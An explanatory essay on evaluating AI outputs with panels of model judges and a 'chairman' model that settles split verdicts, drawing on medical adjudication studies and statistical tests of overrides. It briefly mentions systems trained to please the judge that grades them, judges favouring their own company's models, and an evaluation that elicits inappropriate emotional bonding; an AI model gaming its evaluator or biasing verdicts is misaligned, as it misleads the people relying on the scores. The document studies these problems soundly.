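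That inference is reasonable, but two human studies already pointed the same way in each case. The models' agreement adds less than it seems to. In one evaluation, nine panels agreed closely, but each consisted of four models from the same pool of six, so any two panels shared at least two models. Another evaluation compared only three systems, and a correlation across three points can easily be high by chance.

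### Circular evaluation

Agreement is especially misleading when the judge resembles the system it is judging. Laura Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, which covers search engines and chatbots that answer questions from retrieved documents, describes how this can happen even if the judge was accurate at first.

Researchers first check a judge against human assessors on the output of existing systems. If it does well, developers use the same kind of judge inside new systems, for example to rank documents or select training data. Dietz accepts that this often improves the systems, as human assessors have confirmed. But the new systems also learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Its scores then partly measure how closely a system has followed the judge, and the original check no longer applies because it covered a different kind of system.

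She uses BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results, to illustrate the problem. If evaluators defined the relevant documents as the top 20 that BM25 returns, BM25 would get a perfect score regardless of how good it is. Her blog post *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* compares a circular judge to a fifth-grader marking their own paper. The scores are high because the judge has the same blind spots as the system.

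Adding judges does not solve this, according to Dietz, because developers can build the whole panel into their systems too. Adding a chairman does not solve it either, for the same reason. If a company trains a chatbot on answers that a panel and its chairman approved, the chatbot may get better at answering questions, at satisfying that chairman, or both, and the chairman's verdicts would not show which. Dietz's paper is a short argument that draws on earlier studies and does not measure how quickly a judge loses accuracy in this way.

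Her main remedy is to collect fresh human judgements on current systems in every round of evaluation. She also recommends that human experts list the facts a good answer must contain, so that the model only has to check for each one. If an archivist has recorded that the museum opened in 1976, the judges need only compare two dates, so they will disagree less often and a chairman will have less to decide.

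### Why judges split

Judges can disagree because one made a mistake, because the rubric is unclear, or because the item has no single right answer. A chairman can issue a verdict in all three cases, but what the verdict means depends on why the judges disagreed.

Perhaps the museum in the example did open in 1976, and Judges 1 and 2 overlooked this. The question has a right answer, and a chairman that can open the museum's website may find it. Adjudication can make the panel more accurate on such items if the chairman is better at them than the majority.

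Now suppose that the museum received its first visitors in a temporary hall in 1974 and moved to its present building in 1976. The judges may know both dates and still disagree, because the rubric doesn't define "opening". A chairman has to pick a definition. It may pick one that the evaluator didn't intend, or count the temporary hall for this museum and the permanent building for the next. It would be better for the evaluator to choose the definition and then have the panel judge every affected item again, including unanimous ones, since all three judges may have assumed the wrong definition.

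For some items, neither more evidence nor a better rubric would show which verdict is correct. Suppose a user asks whether to move home to look after a parent, and two of three judges prefer a gentle reply to a blunt one. A chairman that chooses between the replies adds a fourth preference, and no fact could make its choice an improvement on the majority verdict or a mistake.

The argument for keeping the distribution of verdicts is strongest for such items. If 60% of users preferred chatbot A's advice to chatbot B's on each of 100 dilemmas, a chairman that always picked the more popular reply would give A a 100 to 0 win. The 60 to 40 distribution describes users' preferences much better.

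An evaluator can keep the distribution of verdicts and still reach a single decision by applying a rule, such as blocking a message if any of three judges considers it dangerous. Many uses do need one decision, such as whether to release a model or let a message through a safety filter, and this is the usual argument for adjudication. The blocking rule makes it clear which mistake the evaluator is more anxious to avoid. With a chairman, the evaluator has to put this preference into the instructions and hope that the model follows it.

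The split in a panel's verdicts is also a poor guide to how people would divide, so an evaluator who wants to measure human disagreement has to ask people. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges sometimes agreed on items that divided the human annotators.

An evaluator can investigate why a panel splits by rerunning the judges on a sample of split items. A verdict that changes from run to run suggests random error. If each judge's verdict stays the same, the evaluator can ask which definition each judge applied. If well-informed people agree on the facts and the definition but still choose different answers, the item probably has no single right answer.

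### Discussion among eye specialists

Doctors who grade medical images face the same choice between voting and adjudication. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs of diabetic patients' retinas for diabetic retinopathy, on a five-point scale from no disease to the most severe form. They then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

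The discussion changed the majority grade on 113 photographs (6.2%), raising 97 grades and lowering 16. Before the discussion, individual specialists had identified 74% to 82% of the 210 cases that the consensus classed as moderate or worse. Their majority grade had identified 88.1%, missing 25.

These figures cannot prove that the consensus was better than the vote, even though they favor it, because the consensus was the reference label and any procedure is 100% accurate when measured against itself. The researchers had no later examination or outcome to show which grade was right.

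They do offer some indirect evidence. A separate group of three ophthalmologists also graded the photographs, and a retina specialist then examined all 193 cases in which this group's majority differed from the consensus. The specialist judged that the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, in 69 cases. Another 39 disagreements were about whether a mark was a sign of disease or an artifact, such as dust on the lens. Many of these seem to be mistakes that a second look could correct. But the specialist knew both grades and may have been inclined to trust the consensus.

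The researchers also trained a computer model to detect the disease. Giving it sharper images improved its agreement with the consensus, but only slightly improved its agreement with the majority grades. This suggests that the consensus captured fine detail that the majority had missed. The evidence isn't fully independent, though, because the researchers had tuned the model using other photographs that specialists had graded by the same procedure.

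Some of the disagreements came from an unclear rubric. For example, the specialists found that the standard definitions did not always separate moderate from severe disease. Many disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions.

The specialists had also been using different rules for macular edema, a swelling near the centre of the retina. Some treated fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre as a warning sign, although the limit in the standard protocol was one (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye). They agreed to use one disc diameter and rechecked every photograph that might show the condition. But for the photographs used to tune the model, the agreed limit was two. The same eye could therefore have been labelled as having macular edema in one set but not in the other, even though both sets were fully adjudicated.

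### Arbitration of mammograms

Breast screening provides better evidence because doctors often learn later who had cancer. In many European programmes, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group decides.

Arbitration reduces the number of recalls. Diagnostic Imaging reports on a study of 805,206 women in the United Kingdom in which at least one reader wanted to recall 6.19% of the women, but only 4.08% were recalled after arbitration. Dismissing women at random could have produced the same reduction, so only the women's later health can show whether the arbitrators dismissed the right ones.

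*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two National Health Service centres in London, with 39 months of follow-up. In one arm, both original readers were human, and in the other, an AI tool from Google replaced the second reader. Pairs of human readers then arbitrated only the disagreements at one centre, and every case that either reader wanted to recall at the other.

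The table shows the share of cancers that led to a recall, grouped by when doctors found them. An interval cancer is one that appears between two screening rounds. "Before" means that at least one of the two readers wanted a recall.

| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
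| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer who were not recalled | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The first figure is 100% by definition, because the original readers had found those cancers. Arbitration prevented many unnecessary recalls in both arms, but it also cleared some women who had cancer. Wang and colleagues' chairman had a similar trade-off when it checked findings about faulty mathematical steps.

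On its own, the AI tool flagged 27% of the interval cancers and 29% of the cancers found at the next screening, roughly twice the share that the two human readers flagged between them. Most of that advantage disappeared at arbitration. The arbitrators overruled 2,307 of the tool's 3,124 false recalls, but also 93 recalls of women who did have cancer. They corrected almost 25 errors for every one they introduced, but the two kinds of error are hardly equal in importance, because an unnecessary recall means further tests and worry, while a missed cancer may grow for months or years.

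The ratio is also weak evidence of the arbitrators' skill, because cancer was rare. Of the 8,732 cases they reviewed, 8,148 (93%) involved women without cancer, so arbitrators who dismissed every case would have been right 93% of the time.

Some of the 93 corruptions were understandable. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of them. In 36 of those 84, the tool had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators rejected a correct verdict that came with a bad reason. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer. The arbitrators could also compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, which the tool did not analyse, and this may have misled them when they saw no change.

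In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) followed a larger group, 487,118 women in Norway. Two radiologists scored each mammogram independently. If either found anything suspicious, they discussed whether to recall the woman, with a third radiologist if necessary.

Only one of the two radiologists had flagged 697 (23%) of the 3,024 cancers found at screening, so a rule that required both to agree would have missed them. The radiologists found these cancers by recalling about a quarter of the women on whom they had disagreed. This is the best evidence here that discussion can recover what only one person noticed.

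The discussion also led the radiologists to dismiss 30,242 examinations, most of which the two readers had scored differently. Within two years, 117 of these women (0.39%) had an interval cancer, compared with 735 (0.17%) of the roughly 437,000 women whom both radiologists had scored as normal. After adjustment for age and whether it was the woman's first screening, the odds were 2.4 times as high. This doesn't mean the dismissals were wrong, since over 99% of the dismissed women had no interval cancer and some of the cancers may not have been visible at the time. But although both groups had received the same negative result, the original disagreement still helped to predict which women were at greater risk.

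### A third rater for essays

Essay examiners use a similar procedure. Two raters score an essay, and if their scores are too far apart, a third rater, often a more experienced one, scores it too. The examiners then need a rule for combining the scores. Suppose the first two raters give 2 and 5, and the third gives 4. The final score is 4 if the third rater's score replaces the others, 4.5 if the examiners average the two closest scores, and 3.7 if they average all three.

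Each of these rules gives every essay a final score, and no later event shows which score was right. A student's exam results or university grades might be loosely related to the quality of the essay, but they also depend on many other things. Most of the work that AI judges do, such as rating the clarity or helpfulness of a reply, is therefore more like essay marking than breast screening.

### Advantages that AI panels usually lack

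The retina specialists could look at a photograph together, question one another and revise their definitions. A chairman model typically reads each judge's reason once and can't ask what the judge meant. Models can also debate, but in several of the experiments described earlier, debate did no better than a simple vote.

Human readers' skills are also more independent than those of AI judges. Even if the readers attended the same courses, they have examined different patients and learned from different mistakes. In Kohli's study, nine AI judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. A chairman trained on much the same data may add little, whereas the second radiologist in Norway often noticed a cancer the first had missed.

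The biggest difference is that screening programmes eventually find out about many of their mistakes, because a missed cancer can show up on a later scan. When a chairman wrongly passes a chatbot's answer, probably nothing will happen later to reveal the mistake. Exceptions include computer programs, which an evaluator can test, and forecasts, which come true or don't. For most other items, the evaluator has to get the evidence by having people check a sample of the verdicts.

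### Counting corrections and corruptions

An evaluator can test any chairman by checking its overrides, since the chairman and the majority return the same verdict on every other item.

Suppose a panel and a chairman judge 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect, and the chairman overrides the majority on 60. An evaluator gives these 60 to people who know the subject, mixed with other answers so that they can't tell which verdicts the chairman overrode. They see the question, the answer, the rubric and any sources, but not the verdicts.

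It matters to hide the verdicts because a labeller who sees the chairman's verdict might copy it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* suggests that second readers who could see the first reader's decision tended to copy it, especially when it was a recall. The two readers then agreed more often, fewer cases went to arbitration, and more healthy women had to come back for tests.

If the labels show that 36 of the overrides were corrections and 24 were corruptions, the chairman's net gain is 12 correct verdicts, or 1.2 percentage points across the 1,000 answers.

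McNemar's test assesses whether a difference like this could easily be due to chance. If $b$ is the number of corrections and $c$ the number of corruptions, the statistic is:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(36-24)^2}{36+24} = \frac{144}{60} = 2.4$$

The test assumes that each override is equally likely to be a correction or a corruption. In that case, $b$ and $c$ would both be about 30, and their difference would typically be around √60, or 7.7. The statistic is the square of the actual difference divided by the square of this typical difference. It must reach 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

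A statistic of 2.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.12. If the chairman were no better or worse than the majority, a gap of 12 or more in either direction would occur in roughly one test out of eight. An exact calculation, which treats each override as a coin toss, gives a p-value just over 0.15. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.3 to 2.7 percentage points, so the test does not establish whether the chairman helps.

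More overrides would make the result clearer. With 60 corrections and 40 corruptions, the proportions would be the same, but the statistic would be 4.0 and the p-value 0.046. An evaluator would need about 200 overrides to have an 80% chance of detecting a chairman that is right on 60% of them. At the override rate in this example, that means judging more than 3,000 answers.

Raina and colleagues recorded how often GPT-5.4 correctly predicted the court's decision in 22 cases, using three prompts. It was right 82% of the time with one prompt and 77% with the other two. That apparent gain came from a single case, and McNemar's test found no significant difference between the prompts.

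The basic test also assumes that the overrides are independent. If ten of the 60 concern answers to the same question, one misunderstanding by the chairman could produce ten corruptions. Warren and colleagues used a version of McNemar's test that allows for related cases, and an evaluator with many answers per question should do the same.

A significant result still wouldn't settle whether the chairman is worth using. If the answers are safety-related and each corruption does twice as much harm as a correction does good, 36 corrections and 24 corruptions add up to a net loss. The evaluator should set these weights before seeing the labels.

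The labellers may also find that some overrides have no single right answer. Reporting these separately is better than making the labellers pick a side, which would treat their preference as the truth.

Finally, the test items should resemble the ones the chairman will decide in practice. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges' scores correlated weakly with human judgements when the systems being compared were close in quality. A chairman that passes a test on very good and very bad answers might fail when two leading chatbots differ only slightly.

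### Adding items that the chairman did not override

Checking the 60 overrides can't find errors that the chairman left in place. Suppose the panel was unanimous on 800 of the 1,000 answers, and the labellers check a random 100 of these. If they find four wrong verdicts, the best estimate is 32 errors among the 800, with a plausible range of 13 to 79. The chairman's net gain of 12 would then be small compared with the number of errors it never reviewed.

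The panel split on the other 200 answers, and the chairman upheld the majority on 140 of them. Labelling a sample of these 140 would show how many corrections the chairman missed. This would help to reveal whether a chairman with few corruptions is just reluctant to override the majority. Mixing the sample with the overrides would also hide from the labellers which verdicts were overridden.

### Why a similar model cannot supply the reference labels

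Having another strong model label the overrides saves money, but that model will approve any of the chairman's mistakes that it would also make.

Suppose the same 60 overrides comprise 36 true corrections and 24 true corruptions, and the labelling model labels all the corrections correctly but repeats the chairman's mistake on half of the corruptions. The evaluator would count 48 corrections and 12 corruptions. The apparent gain would triple to 3.6 points, and McNemar's statistic would rise to 21.6, with a p-value far below 0.001. An inconclusive result would then look like very strong evidence, and labelling more items the same way would only make it look stronger.

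Rao and Callison-Burch found that other models repeated about 95% of a judge's most confident errors, so assuming that a model repeats half of another's mistakes is not extreme. Choosing a labelling model from a different company might help a little, but Kohli found that judges from different companies often failed on the same items.

The labels should therefore come from people or from a check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. People make mistakes too, and on difficult items they may make the same ones as the judges. Two labellers working separately will catch some of these mistakes. So will a reviewer who asks for evidence behind each label, as in the check of disputed labels in *JEV-as-a-Judge*.

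Dietz argues that a judge's validation applies only to the datasets, human labels and kinds of system it covered. An evaluator should therefore repeat the override test when the chairman model changes or when developers start training the systems under test on the chairman's verdicts.

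## Should the chairman's verdict change the score or only accompany it?

An evaluator should let a chairman change the primary score, the result that supports the evaluation's main claim, only if that rule was set in advance and tests on labelled items show that the chairman's overrides correct more errors than they introduce. Until then, the evaluator can publish the chairman's verdicts beside the primary score as advisory.

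### Five ways to use a chairman's verdicts

Suppose three judges mark 1,000 answers from one system. They all pass 600, all fail 200 and split on the other 200. The majority passes 120 of the split answers. The chairman then changes 40 of those passes to fails and 10 of the majority's fails to passes. If the chairman also reviewed the unanimous answers, it would fail 30 that the judges passed and pass 10 that they failed.

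| Chairman's role | Published score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Decides every item | 67.0% | The share of answers that the chairman passes |
| Decides split items | 69.0% | The share that all three judges pass, plus the split answers that the chairman passes |
| Breaks ties | 72.0% | The share that a majority passes, since three judges with two labels never tie |
| Gives advisory verdicts | 72.0%, with 69.0% beside it | The share that a majority passes |
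| Sends its overrides to people | 70.2% | The share that a majority passes, after people have corrected some verdicts |

The last row assumes that people agree with 24 of the 40 changes to "fail" and 6 of the 10 changes to "pass". The system's answers and the judges' verdicts are the same in every row, but the score varies by five points.

If the chairman decides every item, the score is a single model's, and the panel's verdicts are only advice. If the chairman decides only split items, the score mixes the panel's standard with the chairman's, in proportions that can differ between systems. If the judges split on 10% of one system's answers and 40% of another's, the chairman decides four times as large a share of the second system's answers. In the finite element study by Hamdi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra made the final classification only when the judges split.

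Having people review the chairman's overrides gives the best evidence about each disputed answer, but it delays the score and requires new human labels for every system. The reviewers also never see the errors that the chairman leaves in place.

### What evaluators do now

The meta-judge in Anthropic's Bloom does not change the headline result. Bloom measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. It generates test conversations, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10 for the behaviour (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). The headline result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The meta-judge then reads the judge's scores and summaries and writes a report on the whole set, including which kinds of scenario brought out the behaviour.

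In one test, the output of Bloom's meta-judge described "some propensity for inappropriate emotional bonding" in an ordinary Claude model. It described the same behaviour as "systematic and concerning" in a version that the researchers had instructed to behave that way. Such comments help readers interpret the scores but don't settle disputed verdicts, so the meta-judge is not a chairman in the sense used here.

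Gupta and colleagues also ask users to cite every Bloom result with its configuration file, which lists the models and settings. This matters because scores can depend on the judge. Anthropic compared judges' scores with human scores on 40 conversations and found a correlation of 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.47 for GPT-5. GPT-5's scores for the same conversation also varied noticeably between attempts, while the Claude models' scores rarely changed. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 are now old, but a newer judge or chairman could also change the scores.

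In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave a second judge an advisory role. They assigned five models two opposing personas at once, such as a buyer and a seller, and studied how the models handled the conflict. The main results use DeepSeek-V3.2's labels of the responses. GLM-5.2 labelled the same responses again as a robustness check.

The two judges broadly agreed on how many responses simply took one side: DeepSeek found 45% and GLM found 47%. They disagreed about responses that looked like compromises. DeepSeek found that 35% of these still leaned towards one persona, and GLM found 54%. The paper's abstract gives the 35%, and an appendix gives the 54%.

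The choice of primary judge was close. On a sample of 120 responses, DeepSeek matched the majority of the other judges 84% of the time and GLM 82%. With GLM as the primary judge, the finding in the abstract would have been that most apparent compromises took a side. The sample measured agreement among models, not with people, so it can't show which judge's result is nearer the truth. Lee and colleagues did not average the judges' labels because the judges used some labels at very different rates. That is a sensible reason to keep one primary judge, but when the result changes this much with the judge, the other judge's result should appear next to the headline figure.

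Tran, He and colleagues (2026) report disputed verdicts more fully in *HistGramBench*. They asked six models to redraw old printed geometry diagrams as code. Software checks most facts about each drawing, such as whether a point lies on a circle, and AI judges decide the rest. If the first two judges disagree, a third decides. Because the judges can answer only "true" or "false", this is a majority vote, as in DAFE.

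No judge may assess a model from its own family, which left three of the six models with only two eligible judges. For those models, the first judge's verdict determines the score and the second's is only recorded. The two judges disagreed on 18% to 27% of the facts they assessed. To see how much these disagreements could affect the scores, Tran and colleagues recalculated them twice, counting every disputed fact first as missing from the drawing and then as present.

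Gemma 4 26B, the leading model, scored 0.589 under the normal rule, 0.571 with the disputed facts counted as missing and 0.607 with them counted as present. Any chairman that decided only those facts would have produced a score in that range. Llama 4 Maverick, which had three eligible judges, came second with 0.524, so Gemma would have kept its lead. The statistical evidence for that lead was weaker. Its adjusted p-value was 0.089, just under the 0.10 threshold, and rose to 0.22 when the disputed facts counted as missing. Tran and colleagues report these figures alongside the ranking and had fixed their main analyses before running the test.

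These bounds need no chairman and no further model calls, but they are useful only when few items are in dispute. In the example with 200 split answers out of 1,000, they would run from 60% to 80%, which is too wide to separate most systems. They also show only how much the disputes could affect the score. Nobody checked the judges' verdicts on the historical diagrams by hand.

### The argument for an advisory role

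The case for keeping the chairman out of the primary score rests on three premises:

1. A primary score should be fixed in advance, repeatable and comparable over time.
2. A chairman can change with each model release, which makes the score harder to repeat and compare.
3. An evaluator who sees two scores before choosing one may pick the more convenient.

Few evaluators would reject the standards in the first premise, although they can conflict. For example, if a benchmark never changes its scoring rule, its new scores stay comparable with its old ones, but any mistakes in the rule also remain.

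A majority vote also becomes impossible to repeat if a company withdraws one of three judges. A chairman makes the problem worse because, as noted earlier, replacing it can change more verdicts than replacing one judge. An evaluator can largely avoid this by using an open-weight chairman, which anyone can store and run again years later.

The risk that an evaluator will pick the higher score is easy to underestimate because both scores may be defensible. Suppose that the voted and adjudicated scores differ by one point on average and that neither is usually higher. An evaluator who always publishes the higher one will inflate results by half a point on average without altering any verdict. Choosing between the scores in this way could also change which of two close systems ranks first. This is a reason to choose the scoring rule before seeing the results, but that rule could still be to use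 the chairman's verdict.

Together, the premises support a fixed rule more strongly than a vote. The vote is still the better default when nobody has tested the chairman, because it doesn't add another model's mistakes.

### The argument for using the better verdict

Suppose the archive confirms that the museum opened in 1976. The majority was then wrong to accept "1974" as correct, and an evaluator who leaves that verdict in the primary score knowingly publishes a number that is partly wrong.

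If a panel splits on 20% of items and the chairman is 15 percentage points more accurate than the majority on those items, scoring by the majority's verdict leaves three more wrong verdicts in every 100 than using the chairman's. Reporting the chairman's verdicts in an appendix doesn't help a reader who looks only at the headline score.

This argument is strong when someone has confirmed the errors. An override alone suggests only that the majority verdict may be wrong, and some overrides replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. The evaluator can correct confirmed errors without letting the chairman's verdict change the score, as long as the same checking procedure applies to every system. Checking only a favoured system's answers would raise its score unfairly.

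The harm from keeping the majority vote also depends on how people use the results. Wrong passes and wrong fails can cancel out in an average score, but not when someone is removing unsafe replies from a dataset. That person should probably use a tested chairman's verdicts now, even if the official score still comes from the vote.

A panel can rank two systems correctly even when its errors don't cancel out. Suppose it misjudges 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and the two systems answer 80% and 70% of questions correctly. They will score 74% and 66%. The order is right, although both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from ten points to eight. If the panel makes more mistakes on one system's answers than on the other's, the order can change.

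### Review committees in clinical trials

Clinical trials offer a comparison. Doctors at each hospital, known as investigators, report events such as strokes, and a central committee of experts may then review the reports. In stroke trials, the committee's decision usually replaces the investigator's in all later analyses, according to *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) points out that there is less agreement on how such committees should work.

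On average, the committees make little difference to a trial's conclusion. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016) pooled 47 trials with 275,078 patients. It divided the odds ratio for the treatment effect based on investigators' reports by the odds ratio based on the committee's decisions. The average result was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04). The review suggests that committees may matter most when the people reporting events know which treatment each patient received.

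The committees change many individual verdicts. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) examined seven trials with 46,691 patients. Two experts reviewed each report separately, the committee discussed their disagreements, and its chair broke any ties. The committees confirmed 88% to 99% of reported cardiovascular deaths but only 62% to 88% of reported hospitalisations for heart failure. Even so, the estimated treatment effects changed little in most of the trials.

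In one of the seven, PARAGON-HF, the choice of verdicts decided whether the result was statistically significant. The trial tested the drug sacubitril-valsartan, and its primary analysis used the committee's decisions. *Recent advances in the treatment of chronic heart failure* reports that this analysis found a rate ratio of 0.87 for hospitalisations and deaths, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.01 and a p-value of 0.06. A ratio below 1 favours the drug, but the interval included 1, so the trial missed its target. When the investigators' reports were used instead, the ratio was 0.84, with an interval of 0.74 to 0.97 and a p-value of 0.01, according to The Hospitalist.

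The committee's verdicts were not clearly better. It rejected 31% of the reported hospitalisations, and nearly 92% of those lacked the paperwork needed for confirmation. Among patients whose first hospitalisation it rejected, 26.5% later died, compared with 27.9% of those whose hospitalisation it confirmed and 10.7% of those with none reported. Many of the rejected events may therefore have been real heart failure, although Wandel and colleagues note that any hospital stay is a bad sign in such patients. They find "limited objective evidence" that adjudicated results are more valid. Novartis, the drug's maker, had an interest in this question, since it sponsored all seven trials and employed several of the researchers.

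The researchers ran the more favourable analysis after the trial, so it could not replace the primary result. Citeline's *Novartis’ Entresto Gains US FDA Panel Nod For New Heart Failure Claim* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still included both analyses in a briefing document for its expert advisers, who then voted 12 to 1 for a new use of the drug. An evaluator can handle a chairman's verdicts in the same way, by keeping the primary score as planned and publishing the chairman's result in full beside it.

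The average result from medicine may not apply to AI judges. These seven trials assigned treatments at random, and the doctors didn't know which treatment each patient had received, so their mistakes should have affected both groups about equally. AI judges may recognise a system's style or favour their own company's model, so their mistakes can affect one system more than another. Correcting those mistakes could change a ranking more often than it changes a trial's result, although the chairman may have the same biases.

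### Promoting the chairman after a test

A compromise is to start with advisory verdicts and promote the chairman once it has passed a published test. The procedure could work like this:

1. The evaluator publishes the chairman's exact version, its prompt and the result it must achieve. For example, the 95% confidence interval for corrections minus corruptions might have to lie entirely above zero.
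2. People label the chairman's overrides without seeing anyone's verdicts, as in the override test described earlier.
3. If the chairman passes, the evaluator announces a date from which it will decide split items.
4. The evaluator rescores older results with the same chairman and keeps the voted scores available.

Rescoring takes only one chairman call per split verdict if the evaluator has stored the systems' answers and the judges' verdicts and reasons. For 40 systems with 1,000 answers each and a 20% split rate, that is 8,000 calls. If an old system's answers are missing, its result should stay in a separate table of voted scores.

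A medical study shows why older results need rescoring when the adjudicator changes. *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)* compares the decisions of two expert committees on 998 possible hospitalisations for heart failure. They agreed on 82.7%. The second committee rejected 102 of the 692 events that the first had accepted, and accepted 71 of the 306 that the first had rejected. The share of events accepted fell from 69.3% to 66.2%, but the comparison between the drug and the placebo hardly changed, because every patient's events had gone through the same process. If a leaderboard changed adjudicators with the same effect on its scores, a new system would appear three points worse than an identical old system that had not been rescored.

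The main difficulty with promotion is that each new chairman needs its own test, which may take about 200 labelled overrides. Reusing one set of labelled items saves money but makes it easier for a chairman to pass by luck. Suppose a chairman that is no better than the vote has a 2.5% chance of passing. If an evaluator tries 20 such chairmen, and their chances are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The evaluator should therefore confirm the winner on new items.

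Letting the chairman's verdict change the score works well for long-running benchmarks that have checkable answers and a chairman model the evaluator can keep unchanged. It works poorly for ratings of tone or advice, because people may disagree about which of the chairman's overrides are corrections. For a one-off evaluation, it is simpler to choose the rule beforehand and publish both scores.

### When the two scores disagree about the winner

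Suppose two systems answer the same 1,000 questions, and three judges mark the answers. System A leads by one point on the majority vote but trails by half a point after the chairman's overrides.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Primary score (majority vote) | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| Advisory score (chairman decides split items) | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| Split items | 180 | 200 |
| Overrides from fail to pass | 20 | 32 |
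| Overrides from pass to fail | 15 | 12 |

The evaluator first has to check whether either lead is larger than chance would explain. Suppose that, on the vote, A alone passes 105 questions and B alone passes 95. The margin of error for the difference is about 1.96 × √200 / 1,000, or 2.8 points. A's lead of 1.0 point therefore has a 95% confidence interval of −1.8 to 3.8. The margin is about the same after the overrides, so B's lead of 0.5 points is no more certain. The report could read:

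> On the primary score, a majority vote of three judges, System A passed 70.0% of items and System B passed 69.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −1.8 to 3.8 points. If a chairman's advisory verdicts replaced the majority vote on split items, B would lead with 71.0% to A's 70.5%. This test does not establish which system is better.

If the evaluator had chosen the chairman's score as primary before the test, B would come first in this paragraph and the last sentence would stay the same.

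People might then label all 79 overrides and find 57 corrections and 22 corruptions. The chairman would easily pass McNemar's test, with a statistic of 15.5. But suppose the 22 corruptions consisted of five of A's answers wrongly passed and three wrongly failed, and twelve of B's wrongly passed and two wrongly failed. These mistakes would have added 0.2 points to A's score and 1.0 to B's. With only the corrections, A would score 70.3% and B 70.0%.

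So a chairman can improve the verdicts overall and still put the wrong system first. A promotion test should count wrong passes and wrong fails separately for each system. The vote was misleading here too, since it made A's lead look more than three times as large as it was. The evaluator can publish the checked scores as an additional result, but replacing the primary score with them now would mean choosing a rule after seeing which system wins.

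### What to report

A report on a panel with a chairman should contain:

- **Both scores for every system**, with confidence intervals and a statement of which score is primary and when the evaluator chose it. In cancer trials where doctors knew the treatment, only about half of the reports that claimed both local and central assessment gave both results, according to *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*.
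- **The share of split items for each system**, with the definition of a split. This is the most that a chairman deciding only split items could change a pass rate.
- **The number and direction of overrides for each system.** Ten changes to "pass" and ten to "fail" leave the score where it was, so the net change alone would hide all 20. If people have labelled the overrides, the report should also give the corrections and corruptions.
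- **The chairman's exact version, settings and full prompt**, the date of the run and the information it received about the judges' verdicts. A product name is not enough if the company updates the model under the same name.
- **Any change in ranking between the two scores**, next to the main ranking, even if neither lead is statistically significant.
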